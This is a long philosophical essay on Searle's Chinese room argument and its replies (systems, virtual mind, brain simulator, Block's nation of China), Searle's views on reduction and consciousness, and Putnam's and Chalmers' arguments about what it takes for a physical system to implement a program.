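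Thought experiments about machines and their parts are much older than Searle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces them back to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing against one another, and nothing that explained a perception. In Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 Soviet story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours receiving binary numbers from their neighbours, doing a small calculation and passing on the results. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

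None of the students could have translated the sentence alone, and none knew they were translating. In one sense the stadium translated it, because a Portuguese sentence went in and a correct Russian one came out. Searle can agree, as he agreed that his adding machine could calculate. So both sides can accept that a whole may have an ability that none of its parts has. They disagree about whether understanding is such an ability. Dneprov's main character thinks it is not, and concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

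Searle answers the systems reply by putting the whole system inside the man. The man memorises the rules and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is only a part of him.

Searle admitted that he was embarrassed to give even this answer, because he found it so implausible that a man and some bits of paper could understand what the man alone did not. He also considered the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language, but he thought the two were nothing alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thought the only reason to say that the Chinese subsystem understands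 Chinese was that it gives the right answers by running a program, and he had been disputing that this is enough for understanding. He is right that merely asserting that the whole system understands Chinese begs the question.

### Copeland's diagnosis

The philosopher Jack Copeland argued in *The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View* (2002) that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from what he says about the man, whether or not the system understands Chinese. Copeland had already set out the problem in detail in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*.

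The original version of the argument infers that manipulating the symbols doesn't enable the system to understand Chinese from the premise that it doesn't enable the man to. This is like arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner has never sold any there. The company may never have done so, but that doesn't follow from the fact about the cleaner. Copeland rejected the argument even though he thought that Schank's program understood nothing.

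Copeland's 2002 paper used a similar example, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but the organisation he belongs to might. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Damper objected that company law creates organisations so that they can own things, and nothing similar is true of the room. This difference is real, but it doesn't save the inference from part to whole, because one case with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that a form of argument is invalid. Damper also questioned whether Copeland's point was new, since someone could take the systems reply to say only that the whole system *might* understand. That seems right, and on this reading the systems reply no longer begs the question.

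The memorising version avoids the problem, because the system is now part of the man instead of the other way round. But it needs another premise, that a person can do whatever any part of them can do. Searle may have found this natural because it often holds. Copeland notes that Searle saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, just as his stomach digests pizza. Searle himself also understands English and digests pizza.

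The principle isn't true in general. For example, your heart would fit in a shoebox, but you wouldn't. Copeland's counterexample involves a mental ability. Researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. Formulas go in through wires and proofs appear on a screen. The man watches without understanding any of it, so he can't prove the theorems even though part of him can.

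Searle could insist that the man can prove them, since part of him can. But then Searle would have to disregard the man's sincere denial. He would also have to disregard the denial of the man who memorised the Chinese program, and his argument depends on believing that man.

The kidnapping story is wildly implausible, as Damper said, but so is Searle's story about memorising the program. If the rule book had a billion entries and the man learned one every second without sleeping, he would need almost 32 years to memorise it. A principle that Searle uses to draw conclusions about one imaginary case must also hold in other imaginary cases.

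Searle could more plausibly reply that the patch of cortex proves theorems only in the sense that an adding machine adds, so the example doesn't show that a part of someone could *understand* something that the person doesn't. Copeland also imagines researchers making the man's liver work like a brain. Suppose they give it every causal power that a Chinese speaker's brain has. By Searle's own standards the liver would then understand Chinese, and the man might still not know a word of it. Searle could say that the liver had become a second person instead of a part of the first. But then the memorised program might be a second person too, and the man's ignorance of Chinese would not be evidence about whether the program understands it.

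Damper's own criticism was that Searle leaves out too much. Nobody, including Searle, knows what it would be like to run such a program in one's head at the speed of a normal conversation. Damper compared this with learning multiplication tables by heart as a child. The more he used the memorised facts to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. The comparison isn't close, because a teacher was explaining what the numbers were for, and Searle's man gets no such help. Still, it makes it less obvious that the man would understand no more Chinese after a lifetime of following the rules.

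### A mind that is neither the man nor the room

Supporters of the virtual mind reply say that running the program might create a new mind that understands Chinese and is distinct from both the man and the system as a whole. Marvin Minsky suggested a version of this reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and David Cole later developed it.

Cole pointed out that Searle says very little about the conversation. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will come from the program and its store of information. They won't describe the man in the room, and they will express beliefs and memories that he doesn't have. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the man.

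He also argued that this someone isn't the whole system. A single program could answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, giving a different life story in each language and denying that it knew the other. If there are any minds here, there seem to be two. One knows only Chinese and the other only Korean, so they are different minds and can't both be identical to the one system that produces them.

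Both of Cole's arguments are about who would understand Chinese if anyone did, and neither shows that anyone does. Supporters of the reply often use video games as an illustration, which has the same limitation. A games console can run one character who speaks Chinese and another who doesn't, so we shouldn't confuse the characters with the console. But Searle would say that the first character's Chinese is only simulated.

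The reply does expose a gap in Searle's original argument. Searle's first premise was that if strong AI is true, any system that runs the program understands Chinese. A defender of strong AI could claim instead that running the program creates something that understands Chinese. The man's failure to understand Chinese is not evidence against this claim, because he is not what running the program is supposed to create. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thought that Searle had never adequately answered this objection.

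The physicist Roger Penrose, one of Searle's allies, imagined enlarging the room to the size of India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing. He found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany their work without affecting their own consciousness. Harnad, another ally, also dismissed the idea of an extra mind as ad hoc. But Damper quotes him as saying that such speculations "show only that the [Chinese room argument] is not a proof", a conclusion that would satisfy most of Searle's critics.

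Cole had a good answer to the appeal to implausibility. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, from receiving chemical signals to passing them on. The neurons would find it very hard to believe that together they produced a person who understood English. If they all thought in Chinese, they might point out that none of them knew any English. Yet Cole does understand English, so what seems plausible to someone doing the work of a part is poor evidence about the whole.

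### Liquidity and causal powers

In this debate functionalists take the holist side, although they usually count as reductionists about the mind. They say that understanding belongs to the whole system, while Searle, who refused to reduce consciousness to the firing of neurons, looks for it in one part of that system, the man in the room.

Yet Searle appealed to wholes too when he wrote about brains. In one chapter of *Minds, Brains and Science*, he compared consciousness to the liquidity of water. No single molecule is wet, but liquidity is a real feature of the water, and the behaviour of the molecules causes it. In the same way, a brain can be thirsty or in pain although none of its neurons is. The next chapter, *Can Computers Think?*, states the general view that the elements of the brain cause mental processes, which are also realised in the structure those elements make up.

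Searle would have to reject the argument that no brain understands English because no neuron does. So he can't consistently conclude that the room doesn't understand Chinese just because one part of it doesn't.

Nobody in this dispute needs causal holism. Water is liquid because its molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay together but weakly enough to slide past each other. The room gives the answers it does because the man follows its rules. Broad's archangel could work out the behaviour of both the water and the room, and neither requires a law that applies only to wholes. Functionalists who say that the system understands Chinese mean that understanding consists in what the parts do together, which is compatible with causal reductionism.

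Searle was therefore not arguing that rooms can't have properties their parts lack. He made this clear in his 1990 article, where he replaced the man with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who do the work of an artificial neural network. Copeland suggests that they could pass one another green tokens for excitatory signals and red ones for inhibitory signals. The Churchlands thought that a big enough gym might have mental features that no one in it had. Searle replied that this was "of course, a possibility", but that it had "nothing to do with computation".

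Searle used the example of his own computers, which give off heat and make a humming noise. He saw no logical reason why they couldn't also give off consciousness, though he thought the idea was scientifically out of the question. If they did, their physical properties would be responsible. Supporters of strong AI can't appeal to those properties, because they hold that it doesn't matter what the computer is made of as long as it runs the right program.

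So Searle can accept that a whole brain has what none of its parts has, and still reject strong AI's claim about the room, provided that brains have something relevant that programs lack. He called this the brain's causal powers, its ability to cause mental states. Anything else that produced a mind would need powers at least equal to these, just as, in his comparison, a diesel engine can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does only if it is powerful enough. He argued that a program has no such powers of its own, because the same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer Joseph Weizenbaum had described, made from toilet paper and small stones.

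The comparison with liquidity fits this view well because liquidity, like laser light, can exist in several materials, but simulating it doesn't produce it. The comparison doesn't show that understanding is also lost in simulation. Addition, too, belongs to a whole calculator rather than to any one of its logic gates, and a simulated calculator still adds.

In his reply to the Churchlands, Searle also argued that anything a parallel network can compute, a person working one step at a time can compute too, so if the man doesn't understand Chinese solely by doing the computations, neither does the network. Copeland noticed that this is hard to reconcile with Searle's remarks about storms. A man who works through the network's computations is simulating the network, and Searle seems to infer that if the simulation doesn't understand Chinese, the network doesn't either. But a computer simulation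 of a storm can't soak anyone's coat, and it doesn't follow that a real storm can't.

Searle can use the word "solely" to defend his argument. If the network understood Chinese solely because of its computation, then anything that did the same computation would understand it too. This argument doesn't confuse a simulation with the thing simulated, but it assumes that the man and the network do the same computation in the sense that matters for understanding. Machines can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different algorithms, so a computational functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters needn't accept that assumption. Even if it is true, the man's failure to understand Chinese is still only a fact about one part of a system.

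The remaining question is whether the room has the right causal powers. John Haugeland, whom Damper quotes, argued that Searle had misdescribed his opponents. In Haugeland's view, something counts as a program only if it can run on a physical system with suitable causal powers, and serious AI is a theory about what kind of causal powers a mind requires. A defender of this theory can agree with Searle that symbols on a page do nothing, while claiming that any machine whose parts affect one another as the program specifies has the powers a mind requires, whatever the machine is made of.

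Searle thought this was obviously false, since no one would say that water pipes understood Chinese. But the system of pipes is another whole made of parts that don't understand Chinese, and finding it absurd that the system could understand doesn't show that it lacks the necessary powers. Shaffer's *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) challenges Searle's claim to have found a logical truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaffer argued that there are possible worlds in which understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. If so, the claim that symbol manipulation never produces understanding is at most true of our world, and it needs evidence. Searle would deny that there are any such worlds, but it is hard to see how the Chinese room could settle the matter if it can't show whether the whole system understands even in our world.

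Physicists can explain why water flows at 20 °C and ice at −20 °C doesn't, although both consist of the same molecules. They can also use the explanation to predict whether an unfamiliar substance will flow, so we don't have to rely on what seems absurd when we judge liquidity. Searle had no comparable account of the powers that produce understanding. He knew that brains had them because he had a brain and understood English, but this gave him no way to test whether a room had them too.

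## Simulating every neuron: the brain simulator reply and qualia

Nobody could say which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding, so one natural response to the Chinese room was to copy everything the neurons do. The designers of Schank's program didn't need to know how a brain stores information about restaurants. The brain simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, instead imagines a program that simulates all the neuron firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads a story and answers questions about it. The program can also run many processes at once, as a brain does. Supporters of the reply argued that anyone who denied that this machine understands the story would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does.

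Searle thought this was an odd reply from a believer in strong AI. Strong AI was supposed to let us understand the mind without studying the brain, just as we can understand a program without studying the hardware. If researchers first had to find out how the brain works, he wrote, they wouldn't bother with AI. This objection has some force against Schank's defenders, but none against the argument from simulation, which starts with neurons. A computational functionalist can also say that copying the neurons is a way to get the right algorithm without knowing what it is.

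### Water pipes for synapses

In his main answer, Searle replaces the baskets of symbols with a huge set of water pipes and valves, which the man in the room operates. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English rule book which valves to open and close. After he has produced all the right "firings", the answers come out at the far end of the pipes.

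The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it obvious that the pipes don't either. Some might say that the man and the pipes understand it together, but he pointed out that the man could memorise the layout and do all the firings in his imagination. Searle concluded that the brain simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it copies which firings happen and in what order, but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

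The example proves that the pattern of firings can exist without the biology, since the pipes contain no neurotransmitters or cell membranes, but computational functionalists already believed that. Searle's argument also depends on the pipes lacking the power to produce understanding, and his only support for this is that it seems obvious. If the pipes did understand Chinese, copying the form of the firings would have been enough to copy that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the evidence is different from that in the original room, where Searle could appeal to what he would know from the inside. The man with the pipes is only helping to run machinery, so we have to rely on an intuition that waterworks don't understand things, much like that of the visitor to Leibniz's mill.

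It also matters what opens the valves. In Searle's version, one valve affects another only because the man consults his book and turns it. But suppose each neuron were a leaking tank that fills from several pipes and, at a certain level, tips over and sends water to other tanks. This is a hydraulic version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The man would only have to pour in the question. The tanks would then share more with the brain than a formal pattern, because each would physically make the next one act, as neurons do. Searle would still deny that the tanks understood Chinese, but not on the grounds that they had only the form of a brain.

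### Down to the atoms

If the simulator copies the wrong things, a programmer might try adding the right ones, such as the chemistry inside the cells. In an interview with Searle, Almond (2009) raised the extreme case of a computer simulating a human brain from a scan of its molecules or atoms, perhaps while connected to the outside world. Almond asked whether the simulation would act like a human being and whether it would be conscious.

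Searle said it made no difference whether the simulation went down to neurons or to subatomic particles. A computer could simulate the digestion of a pizza in the same detail, but it would not digest a real pizza. He also thought a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life.

So Searle's objection applies however detailed a brain simulation is. A program can represent every molecule of a neurotransmitter, but on his view a represented molecule has none of the powers of a real one. The pizza example is open to the same reply as the storm example, because it works only if minds are more like digestion than addition. Still, Searle is right that extra detail doesn't make the machine itself more like a brain. The memory holds more numbers, but the processor does the same kind of work on them.

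Almond contrasted Searle with Penrose, who thinks that brains depend on physical processes that no computer can calculate. If Penrose is right, the simulation of the scanned brain should go wrong somewhere, and the person it represents should stop behaving like a person. A sufficiently accurate simulation would therefore be evidence against Penrose, but not against Searle, who expected it to work.

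### A gym too small for a brain

Searle used the Chinese gym, a hall full of people acting as a neural network, to try to extend his argument to machines that work more like brains. He said that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means, even if its answers are correct. Copeland considered this version as fallacious as the original.

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, also objected to the size of the gym. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections on average. With one person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection, the simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone assembled them and copied all the pathways correctly, the result might be a slow and peculiar but working brain. The Churchlands thought we should then assume by default that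 it would think, although they admitted that their theory of how brains work might be wrong.

Searle's Chinese gym seems so convincing partly because a real gym is small. With one person for each neuron, a thousand people could simulate the nervous systems of about three *C. elegans* worms, which nobody expects to understand Chinese. Our confidence that a real gym wouldn't understand Chinese is therefore a poor guide to a simulation of a human brain, which has about a hundred million times as many neurons. But size alone is not evidence that the larger system would understand anything either.

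Speed has a similar effect. If the man at the water pipes spent one second on each of 10¹⁴ connections, he would take about 3.2 million years to get through them once. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that works out what is happening too slowly can't look after itself. Maudlin replied that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought or consciousness. Dennett seems right about coping with the world, but it is harder to see why a pain would stop being a pain if everything in the brain happened more slowly.

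### The luminous room

The Churchlands' example of the magnet in a dark room belongs to a longer reply, which imitates Searle's argument about form and content. Imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic reasons as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves can't constitute luminance or guarantee it.
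4. So electricity and magnetism can't constitute light or guarantee it.

The critic uses the dark room to support the third premise, just as Searle uses the Chinese room to support his third axiom. Maxwell could have said, correctly, that the slowly waved magnet gave off a kind of light too faint to see, but people would have laughed at him. According to Churchland and Churchland, he would have done better to say that the third premise begged the question, that the dark room proved nothing, and that only further research could show whether light and electromagnetic waves behave the same way. They thought supporters of strong AI could say the same about the Chinese room.

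Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They also expected traditional symbol-manipulating programs to fail, but they based this on how badly such programs did at tasks like recognising objects. They used the luminous room to argue against claiming to know in advance whether symbol manipulation can produce understanding.

Searle argued that because symbols have no causal powers, the comparison with magnetism fails if the Churchlands mean syntax in the abstract. If they mean the physics of the machine that runs the program, he said, the comparison works, but defenders of strong AI can't use it, for the same reason they can't appeal to the heat and humming of his computers.

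This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a program has effects by itself. But a defender of the brain simulator can say that what matters is a physical pattern of parts acting on one another, not an abstract string of symbols or a particular material. Neurons and tipping tanks could both have such a pattern. This leaves open whether an ordinary computer has it too.

The luminous room is less helpful on qualia. In a 1993 essay for The New York Review of Books, Thomas Nagel made the same point about light that Searle made about heat: physicists could reduce it only by setting aside how it appears to us. A reduction of that kind doesn't help us find out whether a system experiences brightness. The Churchlands' example is a good reason not to be sure that a simulated brain lacks understanding or experience, but it gives much less reason to hope that the kind of research that vindicated Maxwell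 would settle whether the simulated brain feels anything.

### From understanding to feeling

Suppose the pipes copy the brain of a Chinese speaker who has toothache. The man at the valves can truthfully report that he feels no pain, but nobody claimed that he would, and he can't tell whether the system around him does.

The man in the room can't tell whether the system understands Chinese either, but Searle separately argued that the system, like the man, has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings. That argument has no obvious counterpart for toothache, which isn't a symbol and doesn't need a meaning. A person could agree with Searle that the symbols in a sealed room mean nothing, because nothing connects them to hamburgers, and still wonder whether the system had a toothache.

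Searle's 1980 paper was about understanding, and more generally about intentionality, the feature of a mental state that makes it about something. By 2010 he was describing its result as a proof that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. In a footnote to the 1980 paper, Searle says that undirected anxiety and depression are not intentional states. A general sense of dread, for example, may not be about anything, so an argument that programs can't give symbols their meanings doesn't show that programs can't produce dread.

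Searle later connected meaning with consciousness through his connection principle, under which an unconscious state counts as mental only if it is the kind of state that could be conscious. For example, you may have believed for years that there is a leaning tower in Pisa, though you rarely think about it. On Searle's view, this was a belief all along only because your brain could produce the conscious thought.

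If the principle is true, anything that understands Chinese must be capable of consciousness. But something can lack that understanding and still have qualia. A baby understands no Chinese and can certainly feel pain. Searle could use the principle to argue in the opposite direction, that a simulated brain understands nothing because it can never be conscious, but he would first have to show that it can never be conscious.

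To apply his argument to qualia, Searle needs a new premise that form by itself is not sufficient for feeling. This closely resembles his axiom that form is not sufficient for content, and he probably saw little difference, since he remarked that pain and love are neither harder nor easier for a computer than thinking. But someone could accept the axiom and reject the new premise, so the premise needs its own support.

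### Block's nation of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined the population of China doing the work of neurons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, every citizen has a list of telephone numbers. At an agreed time, some citizens ring everyone on their lists. Anyone whose phone rings then calls the people on their own list, and so on. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make this pattern match the firing of neurons in the brain of someone in pain.

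Functionalists say that pain is whatever plays the right role in a system, so they seem to have to say that China is now in pain, even if every citizen feels well. Lawrence Davis had described a similar case in a 1974 talk, in which people in offices connected by telephone lines control a giant robot. Block doubted that there would be any pain in his example. Philosophers call such a case an absent qualia objection because the system has the right functions but apparently no feelings.

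The telephone rule is too simple for a real brain, where a neuron usually needs many signals before it fires and some signals inhibit it. Citizens could count their calls and subtract the inhibitory ones. China also had only about a billion people, so each would have to stand for about a hundred neurons. These changes would not make it easier to believe that the country was in pain.

Block's nation of China example is better suited to qualia than Searle's because it doesn't depend on what anybody in the system reports, but it depends even more on what strikes us as absurd. Block himself complained in 1980 that Searle's argument relied on intuitions about which things can think, and said that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions. A functionalist can make the same objection to Block's example.

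Some functionalists accept that the nation might feel pain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that we can't say a simulation by a hundred trillion people isn't conscious, any more than we can say that about any other process. Cole's conscious neurons, who couldn't believe that they added up to a person, make this a little easier to accept. The psychologist Steven Pinker mentioned a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

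These examples weaken the intuition without showing that the nation has feelings. If the nation felt nothing, we would find the idea that it was in pain absurd. But we would probably find it just as absurd if the nation *were* in pain, because we have no experience of recognising pain in anything so spread out. Since the intuition is about equally likely either way, by Bayes' rule it is weak evidence.

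William Lycan and Andy Clark replied that a system made of large functional units might have no qualia, but that this doesn't refute functionalism about smaller units. Clark called his version microfunctionalism and suggested describing the brain at roughly the level of neural networks. This is a good answer to an example in which each office handles something as large as a memory or a desire. It is less helpful against the telephone network, which already copies individual neurons. A microfunctionalist could ask for still smaller units, such as the channels in a cell's membrane, but Block could imagine using more people to simulate those too.

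A functionalist could also exclude China by saying that pain requires neurons. But much of functionalism's appeal was that it allowed creatures with a different biology, such as aliens, to feel pain as we do. A functionalist who gives this up to avoid Block's example has largely accepted his objection.

### Which powers would matter for qualia?

Searle's best positive evidence for the new premise comes from biology, so his case doesn't have to rest on absurd examples. In 1990 he described how a peptide called angiotensin II causes one kind of thirst by acting on the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and making certain neurons fire. He took such cases to show that experiences depend on very specific biological processes. A simulation reproduces the pattern of these processes, but not the processes themselves.

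The example shows what causes thirst in us, but not which features of that cause are essential. The peptide might matter because of its chemistry, or only because it makes those neurons fire. Churchland and Churchland pointed out that an artificial brain doesn't need all the causal powers of a real one, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. They compared such a requirement to demanding that a flying machine lay eggs. They considered it an empirical question which powers are relevant, and described electronic retinas and cochleas built by Carver Mead's group. These responded to real light and sound, and their output was very similar to that of the biological organs, though they contained no neurochemicals.

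Mead's devices are evidence that circuits can do some of the nervous system's work, but not that they can produce qualia. The Churchlands themselves said the artificial retina doesn't see anything. Searle could accept the devices too, since they aren't simulations on an ordinary computer and he thought a silicon mind might be possible.

A more abstract argument for the premise is that no description of a system's organisation entails that it feels anything. We could know every functional fact about the pipes and still ask whether they were in pain. Searle used this argument against functionalism in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the book Nagel was reviewing. It is a serious objection to functionalism as a theory of what pain *is*. If pain were nothing but a functional role, then once we knew that something played that role, it should be obvious whether there was pain, or we should at least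 be able to work it out.

But it doesn't show that the right organisation fails to *produce* pain. According to Searle, a physiological description of the brain doesn't entail that anyone feels anything either, yet he was certain that brains produce feelings. So he can't treat the missing entailment as proof that pipes don't. A functionalist could therefore retreat to the weaker claim that anything organised like a brain will in fact have experiences, even if being organised that way isn't what having an experience means.

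Searle's treatment of robots has a similar problem. In what he called the combination reply, a robot behaves just like a person and has a computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain. Searle agreed that we could not resist crediting this robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, because we would no longer need to assume it had a mind to explain its behaviour.

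A perfect bottom-up simulation of a person would put people in the same position as the robot, because it would explain everything we do by the behaviour of cells, without mentioning thoughts or pains. By Searle's reasoning about the robot, we would then have no need to credit each other with minds. He could answer that each of us knows about consciousness from our own case, and that other people and animals have brains like ours. That similarity is a good reason to think that dogs feel pain, but its absence in the robot only removes one reason to think that the robot does too.

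### Causal and ontological reduction

Searle was confident that neurons are enough for experience, but he refused to say that experience is nothing but neural activity. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC lecture, Searle (1984) called his account of how the brain's elements cause mental processes the outline of a solution to the mind–body problem, and admitted that it was a minority view.

Searle came to describe the relation between consciousness and the brain in terms of two kinds of reduction. A feature of a whole is causally reducible if the behaviour of the parts explains the feature and everything it does. It is ontologically reducible if it is nothing over and above the parts behaving in that way. The solidity of a piston, his usual comparison, is reducible in both senses. Consciousness, in his view, is causally but not ontologically reducible to neurons.

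Searle's reason is that conscious states have what he called a first-person existence. A headache, unlike a mountain, can exist only if someone experiences it. A doctor can still establish as an objective fact that a patient has a headache, but that fact is about something that exists only from the patient's point of view. Searle thought that even a complete description of neurons from the outside would leave out that point of view.

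This explains how Searle could accept a perfectly accurate simulation without becoming a causal holist. If neurons causally explain everything a brain does, a program that correctly represents them should predict every firing, word and movement, leaving no error for a special law of whole brains to explain. In the earlier Bayesian test, Searle would give the simulation the same chance of success as any other causal reductionist would. He would disagree with some of them only about whether the patient's headache is anything more than the neurons whose firing the program predicted.

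His position makes the comparison with solidity harder to defend. A solid piston pushes things because its molecules do, which is easy to accept because its solidity is just the way they behave. Searle says that consciousness is something more than the way neurons behave, but he also told Almond that his own behaviour has to be caused by his inner mental processes. If those processes had effects that the neurons didn't already account for, an accurate simulation of the neurons would eventually go wrong. If they had no effects, Searle would be mistaken about why he acts. He needs conscious states to have exactly the neurons' effects without being the neurons' activity, and solidity isn't an example of that.

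Nagel agreed with Searle that consciousness is irreducibly subjective, but doubted the comparison with water for another reason. We can see why molecules that roll around on each other make a liquid. Nagel wrote in The New York Review of Books that we shouldn't expect to see in the same way why neurons cause pain, even if we knew far more about which ones do. Searle thought the connection was just as necessary in both cases, and blamed the difference on our powers of imagination. We picture molecules and liquids from the outside, but have to imagine pain from the inside. Nagel accepted this explanation, but concluded from it that we don't yet really understand what it means to call a mental state a state of the brain.

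This disagreement affects whether Searle's position fully avoids Broad's. If pain necessarily follows from what neurons do and we just can't see why, there is no extra law. If it doesn't follow, the connection between neurons and pain looks much like the trans-ordinal law that Broad's archangel would have needed to predict the smell of ammonia. Searle would then have accepted something close to causal holism about experience, though he would still reject it about what brains do. As with Broad's smells, a simulation can't show which possibility is true.

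Nagel's other objection was to the word "physical". Searle rejected both dualism and materialism, and said that consciousness is a physical property of the brain even though it is subjective. Nagel replied that physical things by definition exist independently of any point of view. He thought calling an irreducibly subjective property physical "couches an essentially dualistic claim in language that expresses a strong aversion to dualism".

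Searle answered that we should never have started counting the basic kinds of thing. He held that consciousness is a biological process in brains, just as digestion is one in stomachs, and nobody asks whether digestion makes us dualists. But nobody thinks a complete description of the stomach from the outside would leave out digestion, whereas such a description of the brain might leave out consciousness. Nagel had no finished theory either. He preferred the view that mental states are the subjective side of states that also have a physical description, but he called it only "somewhat less unacceptable" than its rivals.

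## Whether running a program is a physical fact about a machine

In his arguments about storms and the Chinese room, Searle assumed that a computer really runs its program. In his 1990 presidential address, he gave up that assumption and wrote that he should have seen the problem ten years earlier. He argued that an object runs a program only relative to someone who treats it as running one. People have toothache whether or not anyone interprets their brains, so if Searle is right, running a program can't be what produces toothache. This would supply the premise he needed, that something could run any given program without having a mind, and it wouldn't depend on what the man in the room understands.

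The Chinese room was meant to show that symbols have no meaning of their own, and the new argument is that physical objects don't contain symbols of their own either.

### The wall behind Searle's back

Alan Turing defined computation using an imaginary machine that writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. Real computers have no such tape. Searle, contrasting computers with carburettors, said that anything that can represent the 0s and 1s is enough. He took two examples from Ned Block, one in which 4 and 7 volts represent the two digits, and another in which cats, mice and cheese replace electrical gates.

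Searle thought this made the definition far too broad, because we could describe anything in terms of 0s and 1s. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could exclude the wall, for example by requiring the program's states to cause one another. His deeper objection was that computation depends on an observer. A rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if someone uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, events in a brain might match the structure of a text editor, but on his view they would be a computation only under somebody's interpretation. Leaves, by contrast, photosynthesize whether or not anyone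 interprets them as doing so.

A commercial computer has users who interpret its symbols. Searle argued that if the brain were a computer in the same sense, it would need a user too, a little person inside the head who reads the symbols. A common reply is that we can break a task that requires intelligence into simpler ones until none of them does. Multiplying six by eight becomes adding six to itself seven times, then operating on binary digits, and finally switching between 0 and 1. Searle answered that someone still has to treat the switch's two positions as 0 and 1.

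He made an exception for people who consciously follow rules. A person doing long division really is following a program, because they follow its rules consciously and this explains what they write down. By this standard the man in the Chinese room really runs the program, while an electronic computer only behaves as if it did. The new argument therefore applies to computers and brains, where nobody inside is consciously following the rules, but not to the original room.

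### A clock that runs a program

Hilary Putnam did more than anyone to establish computational functionalism in the 1960s, but in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988) he offered a proof that undermines it. As Shagrir states it in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, the result is that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and an open system is one that its surroundings can affect.

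The simplest version concerns automata without inputs. Take a machine with three states, A, B and C. It starts in A, goes to B, then to C, and from then on alternates between B and C. Now watch the hour hand of a clock from one o'clock to six:

| Hour hand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's state | A | B | C | B | C | B |

Let A mean "the hand is at 1", B mean "the hand is at 2, 4 or 6", and C mean "the hand is at 3 or 5". Under this key, the clock goes through the machine's states in the right order, and the clock's physics moves it from each state to the next.

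The key would work equally well for any other sequence of states, as long as the object is never in exactly the same state twice during the run. Putnam argued that ordinary objects meet this condition because changing outside influences, such as light and gravity, leave them in a slightly different state at every moment. A rock would therefore work as well as a clock. Schweizer adds that buckets of water and microwave ovens would also share our mental life if this were all that running a program required.

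An object that implements an automaton with inputs and outputs must at least produce the right outputs. But Putnam thought that any object that did so would also count as having the right inner organisation. He concluded that functionalism, which was supposed to improve on behaviourism by taking account of what happens inside, "would imply behaviourism" if it were correct.

### What the clock would have done

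In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that Putnam's proof fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. On his account, a system implements a program only if it goes through the right states in the actual run and would also have done so given other inputs or starting states.

The clock in the table meets this demand, because the automaton has no inputs. If someone moved the hand to 5, it would go on to 6, which is a correct move from C to B. So let us give the automaton a button that sends it back to A:

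| Machine's state | Next state if nobody presses | Next state if somebody presses | What the clock does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Goes to B either way |
| B | C | A | Goes to C either way |
| C | B | A | Goes to B either way |

The clock still matches as long as nobody presses the button. But if somebody had pressed it at three o'clock, the hand would have had to jump back to 1, whereas a real clock moves on to 4. A different key wouldn't help, because the hand reaches 4 whether or not anyone presses, and the same position can't stand for both A and B. The clock gets only three of the six transitions right, so it isn't running this automaton, even when nobody presses the button.

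One could cheat by having each press leave a mark on a strip of paper attached to the clock. "Four o'clock with a mark at three" would then be a different physical state from "four o'clock with no mark", so a new key could assign them to A and B. By six o'clock the key would need 32 entries, one for each possible history of presses, but the clock and its strip would pass the test.

Chalmers therefore requires the computation's states to have parts. The state of a brain consists of the states of its neurons, so a machine that implements the same computation must have a separate part for each neuron, and these parts must affect one another as the neurons do. The strip doesn't meet this requirement because its marks never affect one another.

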